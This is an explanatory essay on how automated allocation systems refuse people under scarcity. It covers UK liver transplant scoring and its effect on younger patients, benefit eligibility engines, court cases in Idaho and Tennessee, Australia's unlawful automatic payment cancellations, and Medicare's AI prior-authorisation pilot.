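# How Automated Allocation Systems Should Refuse Requests Under Scarcity

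## What it means to refuse someone when there is not enough

Allocation under scarcity means deciding who gets something when more people qualify for it than can have it. Transplant services do this with donated organs, hospitals with ventilators in an epidemic, grid operators with electricity and local authorities with hours of home care. Software now does much of the sorting, some of it using machine learning but a good deal using fixed rules or fairly simple statistical scores. Together, the rules, the software and the staff who must follow the rules make up the allocator.

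Sarah Meredith joined the UK waiting list for a liver in July 2021 because of a rare complication of cystic fibrosis. Two years later, when she appeared in BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, she was 31, had moved from Devon to Cambridge to be near the hospital, and had not put her phone on silent since the day she was listed. The call had not come. Nobody doubted that she needed a liver, since patients join the list only after doctors have checked that a transplant is the best treatment for them and that they can recover from it. But for each liver in the national scheme a computer ranks the waiting patients by a score, an estimate of how much each would gain from that particular liver, and the top patient gets the offer. Someone else kept ranking higher. (Meredith did get a liver in the end; Totnes Today's *Sarah receives her liver transplant* puts her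 wait at three years.)

In a scarcity refusal, someone who qualifies is refused because others are ahead of them or nothing is left. Meredith was refused this way each time a liver went to someone else.

Waite, an American patient whose case ProPublica followed, was never ranked for a liver transplant. He had left hospital for a time and interrupted his dialysis, and some staff at Piedmont, a transplant centre, took this as a sign that he would not look after a donated liver. Piedmont refused to put him on its list, and Emory University Hospital in Atlanta and UAB Hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, also declined him. This is an ineligibility refusal, in which the person does not meet the conditions, however many livers are available.

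Both differ from the kind of refusal that people now associate with AI systems. When a chatbot declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, it does so because the request itself is objectionable. The withheld information does not go to someone else instead, and making it more widely available would increase the danger.

A person refused as ineligible can ask whether the condition is fair and whether their record is right, but a person refused because there is not enough may find that every fact on file is correct and the refusal still stands. Telling the second person "you do not qualify" would be false, and it would lead them to try to fix a problem with their eligibility that does not exist.

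The line between refusing someone as ineligible and refusing them because of shortage can blur. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Liver Transplantation* (2026), the eligibility policy of the body that runs organ allocation in the UK, allows an adult to join the ordinary list only if their projected chance of living five years after the operation is more than 50%. The policy adds that this figure may change if donor numbers do. So a patient with a projected chance of 45% is refused as ineligible, but indirectly because of shortage. Scarcity can also affect people before they apply. British Liver Trust's *New research highlights stark inequalities in access to life-saving liver transplants* (2026) describes a study of more than 82,000 people in England with chronic liver disease. Within a year of their first emergency admission, 0.64% had a transplant and nearly 38% had died. Many of those who died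 would have failed an assessment, and some probably never had one and so never appeared on a waiting list.

### What scarcity changes

On 2 December 2026 NHS Blood and Transplant announced that urgently ill children would get priority over adults for suitable hearts from adult donors. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that adults had previously had priority whenever the donor was 16 or older, and that urgent children had waited up to five times as long as urgent adults. The service expects the change to increase heart transplants in children by a third. The change may well be right, but it does not increase the supply of hearts, so nearly all of the extra transplants must use hearts that adults would otherwise have received. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, had earlier told BBC News,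 in a discussion of livers, that "any adjustment to favour one particular group will inevitably disadvantage another group".

*Certifying Priority in Evidence-Based Allocation* (2026) starts from n applicants and q identical units, where q is at least 1 and at most n − 1. Under any rule, at least n − q applicants get nothing, though a better rule can change which ones.

When there is not enough for everyone, a person's result depends on who else applied. Suppose five patients have scores of 81, 74, 70, 66 and 52, and there are two units. The cutoff, meaning the lowest score or rank served in that round, is 74, so the patient with 70 goes without. If the patient with 81 had registered a week later, the patient with 70 would have received a unit, even though nothing about that patient had changed.

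This makes trouble for recourse, the steps that a refused person can take to get a different result next time. Advice of the form "raise your score to 74" assumes a target that stays put, and if everyone follows it the same people lose again. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) measures a related loss, in a setting where many people seek recourse from several providers with limited capacity:

Welfare gap = Σᵢ wᵢ* − Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zᵢⱼ

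Here wᵢ* is the welfare that person i would have with the best provider for them, wᵢⱼ is their welfare with provider j, and zᵢⱼ is 1 if the two are matched and 0 if not. With unlimited capacity the gap is zero. With limited capacity, some people must take a worse provider for them than they would have had if no one else needed a place. The gap also depends partly on how capacity is distributed. Moving capacity towards the providers that most people prefer can shrink the gap substantially, even if the total stays fixed.

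Scarcity can also widen disparities between groups. *The Accuracy Trap* (Moon, Tamura and Guha, 2026) derives a law in which the relative disparity D between two groups grows in proportion to exp(t · ρ · Δ), where t reflects how high scarcity pushes the threshold, ρ how faithfully the score ranks people, and Δ how far apart the groups are to begin with. If t · ρ · Δ is 1, doubling t raises the exponential from about 2.7 to about 7.4. Intuitively, when two groups' scores follow bell curves with slightly different averages, the curves overlap almost entirely in the middle, where a generous cutoff falls. A harsh cutoff falls in the far upper tail, where most people come from the group with the higher average.

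A more accurate score strengthens this effect, and Moon and colleagues conclude that removing bias from the model cannot by itself eliminate it. They tested the law in simulations and on two public systems, in Canadian child welfare and US cancer care. The resulting disparity may not be unjust, because Δ may reflect a real difference in need. This is easier to judge when Δ reflects a difference in what the allocator knows. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, warn that such information gaps can produce very unbalanced allocations. A model with little data on a group tends to predict near-average scores for everyone in it, and when resources are very limited, people with near-average scores get nothing.

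A correct decision can still refuse a qualified person, which is the hardest part to accept. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that the designers of the UK liver scheme considered three goals: treating the sickest first, getting the most years from each liver, and adding the most life compared with no transplant. They chose the third. Everyone on the list needs a transplant, and each goal would pick a different person, so a patient refused under one defensible rule would have received a liver under another. In the year to March 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant counted 1,953 people who were on the liver list at some point. By the end of the year, 897 had received a transplant, 779 were still on the list, 225 had been removed, and 52 had died or come off because their condition deteriorated. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026)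 shows that the active list for all organs grew from 6,260 people in March 2022 to 8,280 in March 2026, while yearly transplants rose only from 4,353 to 4,602.

Contesting a refusal means showing that it was wrong on the facts or the rules as they stood, so it can help only if there was an error. One such error is a priority violation, in which the allocator refuses someone and serves a person ranked below them without a permitted reason. If there was no error, the only remaining argument is about legitimacy. Legitimacy can mean that a refusal deserves acceptance (the normative sense) or that people do in fact accept it (the measured sense), and a refusal can have either without the other.

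### The parts of an allocator

Every allocator starts by collecting data, and people can lose out at this stage. In the UK, a liver patient joins the transplant list on the day NHS Blood and Transplant has received all the required details, and it warns that missing information might cause a delay. The eligibility rule then determines which applicants qualify.

Then the allocator needs an order for serving requests. It can compute a priority score from each person's data and rank people by it, or it can rotate, so that each person or district takes a turn. *Certifying Priority in Evidence-Based Allocation* distinguishes a chain system, which puts everybody in one sequence, from a reserve system, which sets aside units for people with particular labels. Real allocators combine the two. The UK liver scheme ranks most patients by score. Under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver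 Distribution and Allocation* (2025), it also uses a random draw to send about one liver in ten to a separate list of patients with less common conditions, whom it ranks by waiting time. The cutoff depends on supply. For a single liver, it is the rank of the patient whose surgeons accept the organ, so it moves down the list each time a hospital declines.

The notice sent after a decision should carry a reason code, a fixed label recorded with each refusal that states its actual ground. In the liver scheme, the patient who gets the offer receives a phone call, and the others hear nothing. *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, retells a Financial Times investigation in which Meredith discovered by accident that the score existed. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her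 that she would not understand.

An exception is a permitted departure from the standard rule for a case that the rule fits badly. In American liver allocation, a hospital can request one by telling a review board that a patient's score understates the urgency, and it can appeal if the board says no, as UNOS's *Further Enhancements to the National Liver Review Board* explains. An override is a human decision that replaces the system's output in a single case. Meredith's doctors had no way to override the score.

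An appeal is a review of a refusal, requested by the refused person or on their behalf. The UK has treated the two kinds of refusal differently. A patient who falls outside the eligibility criteria can go to a National Appeals Panel. A patient who qualifies but is repeatedly passed over because of their score had no equivalent, according to Narayanan and colleagues. In 2025, a draft official review recommended an appeals process for prioritisation. *NLOS*, a response by PSC Support, a charity for people with a chronic bile duct disease, called for the process to be introduced immediately. The charity added that patients must be able to see and understand their score before any appeal could work.

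Auditors can catch problems that no single patient would notice because they look at many decisions together. NHS Blood and Transplant publishes regular monitoring reports on the liver scheme. In May 2023, after its monitoring committee discussed the matter, it set to zero the factor in the score for whether the patient was in hospital.

Different fields fill these parts in different ways.

In organ allocation, hospitals enter test results and a computer produces a match run, a ranked list of candidates for one donated organ. Staff work down the list until a surgeon accepts the organ. Panels of doctors hear exceptions and appeals, and national bodies audit the process.

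In ventilator triage, clinicians usually score each patient's chance of survival from bedside measurements, and a triage officer or team assigns the ventilators and reviews the assignments as patients improve or decline. The patient or family is told of a refusal in conversation, an appeal must be decided within hours at most, and the decisions are audited after the emergency has passed.

When a grid operator has to cut power, it has more data about circuits than about people. It usually rotates the cuts instead of using a score, though it may exempt certain sites such as hospitals. Households get either a published timetable or no notice, and they have little means of appeal once the power is off.

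Most refusals in benefit systems come from applying an eligibility rule to information from application forms and official records. Many benefits have no further cutoff because everyone who qualifies gets paid. Where the budget is fixed, as it often is for care hours or housing, the system also uses a score or a queue, and the law commonly requires a written notice and a way to appeal.

### Refusals that nobody announces

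Much rationing happens without a decision that anyone could put in a letter. The King's Fund's *Thinking about rationing*, by Rudolf Klein and Jo Maybin, lists six ways in which a health service gives people less: denial, selection, delay, deterrence, deflection to another provider, and dilution. The King's Fund notes elsewhere that the first five restrict access, while dilution lowers the quality of what people get. Denial usually leaves a trace, but dilution is hard to see on paper because people still receive a service.

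Delay is the familiar form of refusal under scarcity. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, a person who received a liver at 39 after waiting more than three years describes being too ill to work by the second year: "I wasn't living; I was existing." That patient counts as a success in the statistics. Delay can also change the reason for a refusal. Some people become so unwell while they wait that they would not survive the surgery, and doctors must then take them off the list as ineligible. A reason code that recorded only their ineligibility would hide the shortage that caused it.

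Scheduling software is a newer way of refusing patients time they need. *Algorithmic Time Rationing* (2026) examines programs that predict how long each medical appointment will take and set the slot accordingly. Algorithmic time rationing means systematically giving too little consultation time to patients who need more than the statistical average. Suppose the program predicts twelve minutes for a patient whose five conditions need twenty-five. The patient gets twelve minutes and leaves with some problems unaddressed. The visit is then recorded as a twelve-minute appointment, and that record is used to train the next model. Billing categories had often already capped consultation length, so the program's predictions also reflect limits unrelated to medical need.

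The preprint models the time allotted to patient p as T(p) = f(C(p), R(p), A(p)), where C is clinical complexity, R is the reimbursement for the visit and A is the AI prediction. It compares three ways of scheduling: equal slots for all, slots set for maximum throughput, and slots that allow for complexity. The patients it considers most at risk of getting too little time include those with several illnesses, low health literacy or mental health problems, along with poorer patients and non-native speakers. The analysis is theoretical. The function separates the influences on allotted time but has no estimated values, and the scenarios use no real scheduling data, so how often patients get too little time remains an open question.

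The mechanism is plausible, though, and a similar one is already known from clinics that overbook. *Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani et al.) describes machine-learning schedulers that put the patients most likely to miss an appointment into double-booked slots. Those who do turn up wait longer, so if the predicted no-shows come mostly from one demographic group, most of the extra waiting falls on that group.

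A patient in either situation has nothing to appeal. To appeal, a patient must know that they were refused and have a dated decision with a stated reason they can dispute. The patient with twelve minutes had their appointment as booked, and does not know that the program set its length or that another patient got thirty. The people most at risk of a short slot may also be the least able to find out. An audit that counts only refusals will miss them as well, because the log records their requests as granted. An allocator that hands out time or quality in varying amounts must therefore record how much each person was judged to need and how much they got, and attach a reason code whenever they got less than they needed. The estimate of need must come from somewhere other than the model that sets the slot, or the two figures will always match.

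## Eligibility rules in automated benefit decisions

When a benefits office turns someone down, it usually sends a letter, so the person at least knows there was a decision. The letter nearly always describes an ineligibility refusal, for example because the person's income was too high, a document never arrived, or a condition was not met. Many agencies now make these decisions with an eligibility engine, a program that collects facts about a person and checks them against the conditions of the benefit. Most engines consist of fixed rules, and some include a statistical formula. A shortage of money can affect the decision at several points without being mentioned in the letter.

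### From records to a letter

An engine starts by pulling data from the application form, wage records from the tax authority, household details from another benefit, and perhaps a disability assessment. It links these records by an identity number, or by name and date of birth. Small error rates add up. If a decision needs ten items and each is right 98% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so roughly 18 people in 100 would have at least one error on file.

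The engine then calculates the quantities the rules need, such as household size or income per fortnight, and applies the rules in sequence. If it stops at the first failed condition, the refusal letter will give only one reason, and a person who fixes that problem may be refused again for another. Stopping early does more damage when people can qualify for a benefit in several ways, because someone who fails as a low-income parent may still qualify through a disability that the engine hasn't checked.

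Eventually a field will be blank or two records will conflict. The program can then refuse, continue as before, or prompt the person for information. Its default outcome is the one it produces without further instruction. Finally, the software inserts the result into a letter template.

Budget pressure affects benefit decisions most openly through thresholds, because a legislature that lowers an income limit has to publish the new figure. An agency can also cap hours or reduce a number in a formula, so that people who still qualify get less help. The least visible method is to count missing data against the applicant, which saves money without changing the published conditions. A reason code such as "income not verified" would then give no sign that the budget was a factor.

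### One wrong income record

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) lists the ordinary range of JobSeeker Payment, the Australian unemployment benefit, as A$715.10 to A$836.50 a fortnight. Take an imaginary benefit of A$800 a fortnight, with an income limit of A$1,000. A claimant earns A$300 a fortnight from part-time work. Her employer reports four fortnights' wages late and all at once, so the wage record shows A$1,200 where she declared A$300. The engine compares A$1,200 with the limit, and she fails the income rule. Suppose it takes six weeks, or three payments, to establish her actual income.

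Under "refuse by default", her payments stop at once. She goes without A$2,400 while the agency corrects the record, and if she doesn't dispute the decision, she may never receive the money. Under "continue by default", she receives her money throughout. Under "ask first", the agency sends her both figures and gives her two weeks to reply while the payments continue. She sends her payslips, the agency corrects the record and she loses no money.

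The default also applies to people whose income is too high. In a hypothetical group of 100 claimants with a mismatch like hers, 30 are entitled to the money and 70 are not. Under "ask first", six of the 30 fail to reply and lose their second and third payments, while the 70 each receive one payment before the agency stops paying them.

| Default | Withheld from the 30 who are entitled | Paid to the 70 who are not |
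|---|---|---|
| Refuse | A$72,000 | A$0 |
| Continue | A$0 | A$168,000 |
| Ask first | A$9,600 | A$56,000 |

Compared with refusing, asking first reduces the money wrongly withheld by A$62,400, but it increases the money wrongly paid by A$56,000 and takes staff time to read replies. Asking is still better even if a dollar withheld from someone who needs it counts for no more than a dollar overpaid. The withheld dollar should count for more, because the benefit is below the poverty line, which the Ombudsman puts at A$978 a fortnight for a single adult, and because an agency can recover an overpayment gradually, though recovery causes hardship too.

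The answer depends heavily on how often the mismatches are false alarms. If only five of the 100 claimants were entitled, and one of those five did not reply, asking first would prevent A$10,400 from being wrongly withheld but lead to A$76,000 in overpayments. Asking first would then be justified only if a dollar wrongly withheld counted about seven times as much as a dollar overpaid. So an agency cannot choose a default sensibly until it has checked a sample of its mismatches by hand.

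For people already receiving a benefit, "ask first" looks like the right starting point. If someone does not reply, staff should contact the employer before treating the silence as an admission, because some of these people are ill, have moved, or cannot read the letter. A new applicant has no payment to continue, so the nearest equivalent is a provisional payment with a deadline for the agency. Where the budget is fixed, money paid out during the check is not available to others in the queue, which is a reason to check quickly.

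### Home-care hours by formula

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. The state then had them fill in an assessment instead, and a fixed algorithm sorted each person into a category with a set number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and the *Ledgerwood* litigation revealed errors in how the software handled diabetes and cerebral palsy. In 2018 a state judge stopped the state from using the algorithm because the agency had adopted it without the public notice the law required.

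A similar dispute in Idaho is better documented. Through Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities, the state pays for support at home for adults with developmental disabilities who could otherwise live in an institution. An assessor visits the person, ticks boxes on a six-page inventory and types the answers into a form. A "budget tool" then uses the answers to calculate a yearly sum. *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, describes the tool as a statistical model that predicts a person's needs from their characteristics.

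The tool starts everyone at the same dollar amount, then adds or subtracts money for each answer. For one plaintiff, K.C., it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, for a subtotal of $30,167.94 before the remaining items. The software then exported the total directly into a letter.

In July 2011 Idaho changed the weights in its budget formula, dropped some variables and cut the constant from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75. Many budgets fell, though by much less than the constant did, because the new weight for living situation offset part of the cut. The letters gave each person a dollar figure but no reason for the reduction. *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case page from the ACLU of Idaho, which represented the participants, reports that the state called its reasons "trade secrets".

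The tool was built on poor data. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) recounts that the state began with 3,512 participant records and could use only 733 of them, about 21%. The others had errors, unmatched identity numbers or missing assessments, and one showed a budget of $24 million. Idaho replied that the final sample was still statistically large enough. Its size might have been sufficient if the losses had been random, but the state's own analyst found one region substantially underrepresented because of a change in its record-keeping.

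Idaho's staff estimated that the tool gave too little to between 10% and 15% of participants, or 360 to 540 people in a programme of about 3,600. Idaho had never checked the actual number. The state correctly pointed out that the average participant spent less than their budget, but this did not help the participants whose budgets were too low. When staff had reviewed individual budgets by hand, they had raised 62% of them. That figure is high, but it is not the tool's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a budget that is too low. Idaho had since abolished these reviews. Participants could still appeal, under a "health and safety" test that had no written definition.

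The appeals court had already upheld an order blocking the cuts until the state sent adequate notices, an order that restored about $30 million a year in assistance, by the count in the ACLU's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare*. In 2016 the district court went further and held that the tool's unreliability itself violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. It required Idaho to:

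- define "health and safety" in writing, and say what documents would satisfy it;
- give reasons when it rejected a request for review;
- secure a commitment from a competent helper for each participant before confirming a cut;
- let participants see and use the scoring booklet behind their assessment;
- plan, together with the participants' lawyers, how to improve the tool and test it regularly.

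The judge did not ban the formula and wrote that he was not requiring perfection. The later settlement, summarised in the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*, included the written standard, copies of the scoring and clearer letters. The ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) reports that the state later tried to keep the manual for a newer assessment secret, lost, asked the court to reconsider and lost again. The state had still not finished a new budget system.

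In Tennessee, the errors occurred in the earlier steps, where an engine gathers data and applies the rules. TennCare, the state's Medicaid programme, used a rules engine called TEDS to decide who kept their coverage. Deloitte and other contractors built TEDS for more than $400 million. In August 2024, in *A.M.C. v. Smith*, a federal judge found that TEDS often failed to load the right data and placed people in the wrong households. It also ended coverage for some people without properly considering every category they might qualify under. He ruled that TennCare had broken Medicaid law and denied people due process.

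### Australia's automatic cancellations

An engine can also apply the wrong law to sound data. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, whose software uses fixed rules, penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or do not apply for enough jobs. They collect demerit points, and after five points and an assessment they can enter a "Penalty Zone". There they lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' for the second. After the third, their payment is cancelled, and they must wait four weeks and apply again.

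Until April 2022, the law required the government to cancel the payment if an official found no reasonable excuse for the third failure. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so the official also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. But nobody changed the software. An official still decided whether there was a reasonable excuse, but the software cancelled the payment as soon as the official recorded a failure, which left no opportunity to consider whether cancellation was appropriate.

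The Commonwealth Ombudsman traced the mistake to two teams in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR). The policy staff assumed that the lawyers knew how much of the process was automatic, and the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the amendment. Software tests missed the mistake because they compared the program with the agencies' own business rules, which had not changed. Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else, but the department did not stop the cancellations until 4 July 2024, almost ten months later. Another 45 people then lost payments automatically under a separate provision that the department had not yet paused.

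The main error produced 985 unlawful decisions affecting 964 people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that 46% of those affected were First Nations people, who on average made up 16% of people using the employment service. About a quarter had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness, that an official with discretion might have considered. Some of the 964 would probably have lost their payments anyway after proper consideration. By December 2025 the government had repaid 604 of the 964 a total of A$872,963.80, or about A$1,445 each, which is roughly four weeks of benefit at the lowest rate. The Ombudsman judged the repayment scheme unfair because people who wanted more had to find old records to prove losses that the agencies had caused.

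Duggan (2026), the head of the department, wrote in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* in August 2026 that these cancellations would stay paused until officials were making the decisions, probably in early 2027. But according to DEWR, since 26 October 2026 the government can again make a different kind of cancellation, when someone fails to get back in touch within four weeks of being told to. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, counts more than 80,000 cancellations under these rules in a single year before the pause, and reports that callers routinely wait more than three hours on the helpline for unfair penalties. Some people may therefore lose payments for failing to make contact because nobody answered their call. The Digital Protections Framework, a set of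 safeguards that Parliament ordered in 2022, is still only a draft.

### Veterans' claims and Medicare approvals

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses an automated tool to speed up the review of disability and other claims. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026), an investigation published in November, reports that, according to employees, the tool makes mistakes that can delay benefits or lead to wrongful denials. A member of Congress had passed on similar complaints from staff in July. Officials answered that the technology would not replace human claims processors (Robles, 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*).

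A human processor is a weak safeguard if the tool has left something out of the file and the processor has no time to look for it. Processors at the VA are short of time. *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) links wrong denials and long appeals to the department's drive to clear waiting claims. Hurried people make mistakes even without a tool, so it is hard to tell how much the software is to blame. The VA could separate the effects of the software from those of time pressure by having experienced staff re-decide a random sample of claims, some prepared with the tool and some without, under the same time limits.

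The WISeR pilot, which began on 1 January 2026, brings machine learning closer to the decision. In six states, patients on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65, now need approval before treatment (prior authorisation) for more than a dozen procedures, such as steroid injections in the spine. Private companies review the requests, and the Medicare agency, CMS, invited them to use AI.

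Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the AI companies receive a percentage of the savings from requests that do not end in a paid claim, whereas Medicare's regular contractors recover the cost of their reviews. As safeguards, CMS requires a human clinician to review every denial, withholds a company's payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and reduces its pay for low quality scores.

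The appeal rule does little to deter wrongful refusals if few patients appeal. Suppose a company's share is 10%, so it receives $500 for wrongly refusing a $5,000 procedure. If 10% of refused patients appeal and 80% of those win, the company loses its payment in 8% of such cases and still earns $460 on average. These figures are hypothetical, but few refused patients appeal in Medicare's private plans. A better rule would require CMS to re-examine a random sample of refusals and charge the company for each wrong one, at a rate high enough to account for the wrong refusals outside the sample.

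The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the programme's records. On 27 October 2026 it published more than 800 pages, which Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, introduce. Hanson describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six contractors within three months of the launch:

| Contractor | State | What CMS raised |
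|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | New Jersey | 459 cases without a decision letter, some 23 days old, against a limit of three days |
| Zyter | Arizona | No decision letters sent to providers or patients |
| Virtix Health | Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of denials |
| Innovaccer | Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extension to 5 February |

Genzeon took responsibility and said that it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and technical faults that had not affected its clinical reviews. The letters do not establish that anyone lost care they needed, though an earlier release of about 1,000 pages included reports of harm to patients, according to *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026). Most of CMS's complaints in these letters concerned ordinary administration, but never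 sending a waiting patient a decision letter has the same effect as refusing the request.

### Speed, consistency and cost

Agencies have good reasons to automate. Backlogs hurt people who qualify, caseworkers disagree with one another, and money spent on paperwork or fraud does not help the people benefits are meant for. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that federal officials defend WISeR as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs, and CMS cites an estimate that about a quarter of US health spending is waste. The failures in this section came to light through lawsuits, complaints and investigations, so they are good evidence of how automated systems go wrong but poor evidence of how often. None includes a matched comparison with human decisions.

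WISeR has been slow so far. Hanson cites an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals in which approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be finished in about two weeks. The survey came from the hospitals' own association, which has an interest in the result, but CMS's letters also describe backlogs. The Australian software cancelled a payment as soon as an official recorded a failure, but people who lost money unlawfully in 2022 were still waiting for compensation three years later. An agency that advertises its processing time should also publish how long it takes to correct a wrong refusal.

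Consistency is the stronger argument for automation, and human decisions in the same Australian programme support it. Private employment firms issue many of the demerits there, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that officials overturned a high proportion of the firms' decisions. Software treats like cases alike if its inputs are alike. In Idaho they were not always alike, because assessors copied scores by hand from about 17 pages onto worksheets, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. A consistently applied rule that is wrong affects everyone it applies to. This should make repair easier, because one query can find every affected person and the agency can pay them all without waiting for claims. The Ombudsman had suggested such large-scale repair in his first report, but the department reviewed the 964 people's cases individually.

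The agency's accounts show the savings from automation but omit much of the expense. Washington hospitals hired staff to handle the WISeR paperwork. In Idaho, a service coordinator said an appeal involved hours of gathering documents and then a hearing of two to four hours, and that whoever helped was generally unpaid. The court also ordered the state to pay $400,234.26 in the participants' legal fees. The Point (2026) reports that Australia has budgeted A$44 million to fix its compliance system, most of it for human decision-makers.

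## Ranking and cutoffs in organ allocation

The worst failures in the benefit systems came from wrong data and outdated rules. The UK's long argument over liver allocation has been about the formula itself, the Transplant Benefit Score, which is the priority score that kept Sarah Meredith waiting. People would still dispute it even if every blood test on file were right.

### How the Transplant Benefit Score works

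The score applies to livers from donors who died after a brain injury. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Mehew, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) lists the order in which patients are offered these livers. People who will not live long without a transplant come first, followed by small groups such as patients with hepatoblastoma (a liver tumour of early childhood) and those who also need a heart or lungs. The computer scores the adults on the ordinary list only after these groups. Until March 2018, each liver that reached this last step went to a transplant centre, whose doctors chose the patient.

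For every patient, the computer predicts two survival curves over the next five years. The first, called M1, is for a patient who stays on the waiting list. The second, M2, is for the same patient with this particular liver, so it also depends on the donor's age, health and cause of death. The score is the area between the curves:

TBS = ∫₀⁵ [S_M2(t) − S_M1(t)] dt

S(t) is the probability that the patient is alive after t years. The area under a survival curve is the average time a patient would live within the period, measured in days, so no score can exceed about 1,826. A patient who can expect 400 of those days without a transplant and 1,600 with this liver scores 1,200. The computer ranks patients with a suitable blood group and weight, and the patient with the highest score gets the offer.

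Both predictions come from Cox regression, a statistical method dating from 1972. It takes a baseline curve for a reference patient and raises it to a power:

S(t) = S₀(t)^r, where r = exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

The x's are facts such as age, diagnosis and blood results, and the β's are weights estimated from past patients. If 60% of reference patients survive a year, someone at twice the risk (r = 2) has a 36% chance (0.6²) of doing so. Narayanan and colleagues call the score AI because it comes from data-driven optimisation and uses 28 variables, too many for a doctor or patient to follow in their head. It is still a regression formula, and most people would not call it machine learning.

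M1 is the harder model to estimate, because no one can observe how long a transplant recipient would have lived without the transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) explains how its statisticians handled this when they updated the score using 8,393 registrations from 2006 to 2016. In those years livers generally went to the patients in greatest need, so the patients left on the list were healthier than the recipients, and a simple count would have underestimated the risk of waiting. The statisticians therefore gave extra weight to patients who resembled the recipients but had not received a liver. If half the patients of some type had received one, each of the others would count roughly twice.

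That correction made the estimates less certain, and it could not make up for the lack of data on long waits, since few people are still on the list after two years. The team looked at other registries for the later part of the curve and agreed to use a simulated baseline. As a result, much of the five-year prediction for waiting patients is an informed guess.

The score also decides only a minority of liver transplants. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, counts 6,623 UK transplants from deceased donors since the scheme began. Patients picked by the score received 2,389 of those livers, or 36%. Most of the rest went to urgent patients or to patients whom hospitals chose themselves. A high score does not guarantee a transplant either, because surgeons can turn a liver down. The typical patient with a named offer had two such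 offers, but 69 patients had at least 11 each, and one had 34.

### What a five-year window does to the ranking

Suppose, unrealistically, that doctors knew exactly how long three patients would live. A 30-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 33 with one. A 62-year-old would live 1 year without and 13 with. A 58-year-old with liver cancer, whose liver still works fairly well, would live 4 years without and 14 with. If the score counts only the first W years, each patient's benefit is:

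min(W, years with a transplant) − min(W, years without)

| Window | 30-year-old | 62-year-old | 58-year-old with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 years | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 years | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| 20 years | 17 | 12 | 10 |
| No limit | 30 | 12 | 10 |

With a five-year window, the 62-year-old gets the liver, although the 30-year-old would gain two and a half times as much life from it. The 30-year-old ranks first only if the window is longer than 15 years. The cancer patient never ranks first and fares worst with the short window, with a benefit that is a quarter of the 62-year-old's at five years and five-sixths with no limit. Prediction errors also matter more with a short window. If the model predicts that the cancer patient would survive 5 years without a transplant instead of 4, the five-year benefit falls from 1 year to 0, while the unlimited benefit falls only from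 10 years to 9.

All three patients would outlive the window with a new liver, so the first term is 5 for each and the ranking depends entirely on how soon they would die without one. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the real scheme behaves similarly. Predicted survival after a transplant is about four and a half years for most groups of patients, so M2 barely affects the order. The score mostly measures need, even though the main argument for adopting it was that it would account for survival after transplant.

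The effect on younger patients is large. In *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) calculated benefit scores using synthetic data and the records of 2,093 patients assessed at the Scottish transplant unit. Patients aged 60 or over and patients aged 25 to 49 had the same median score, 56, on UKELD, a measure of liver disease based on blood tests. The usual minimum for joining the list is 49. But the median benefit score was 1,317 days for the older group and 706 days for the younger group.

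Nearly all of that difference came from M1. The two groups' median predicted survival after a transplant was 1,599 and 1,573 days. Without a transplant, it was 263 days for the older patients and 861 for the younger. Some older patients could reach a score likely to bring an offer with a UKELD below 49, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which means very urgent disease.

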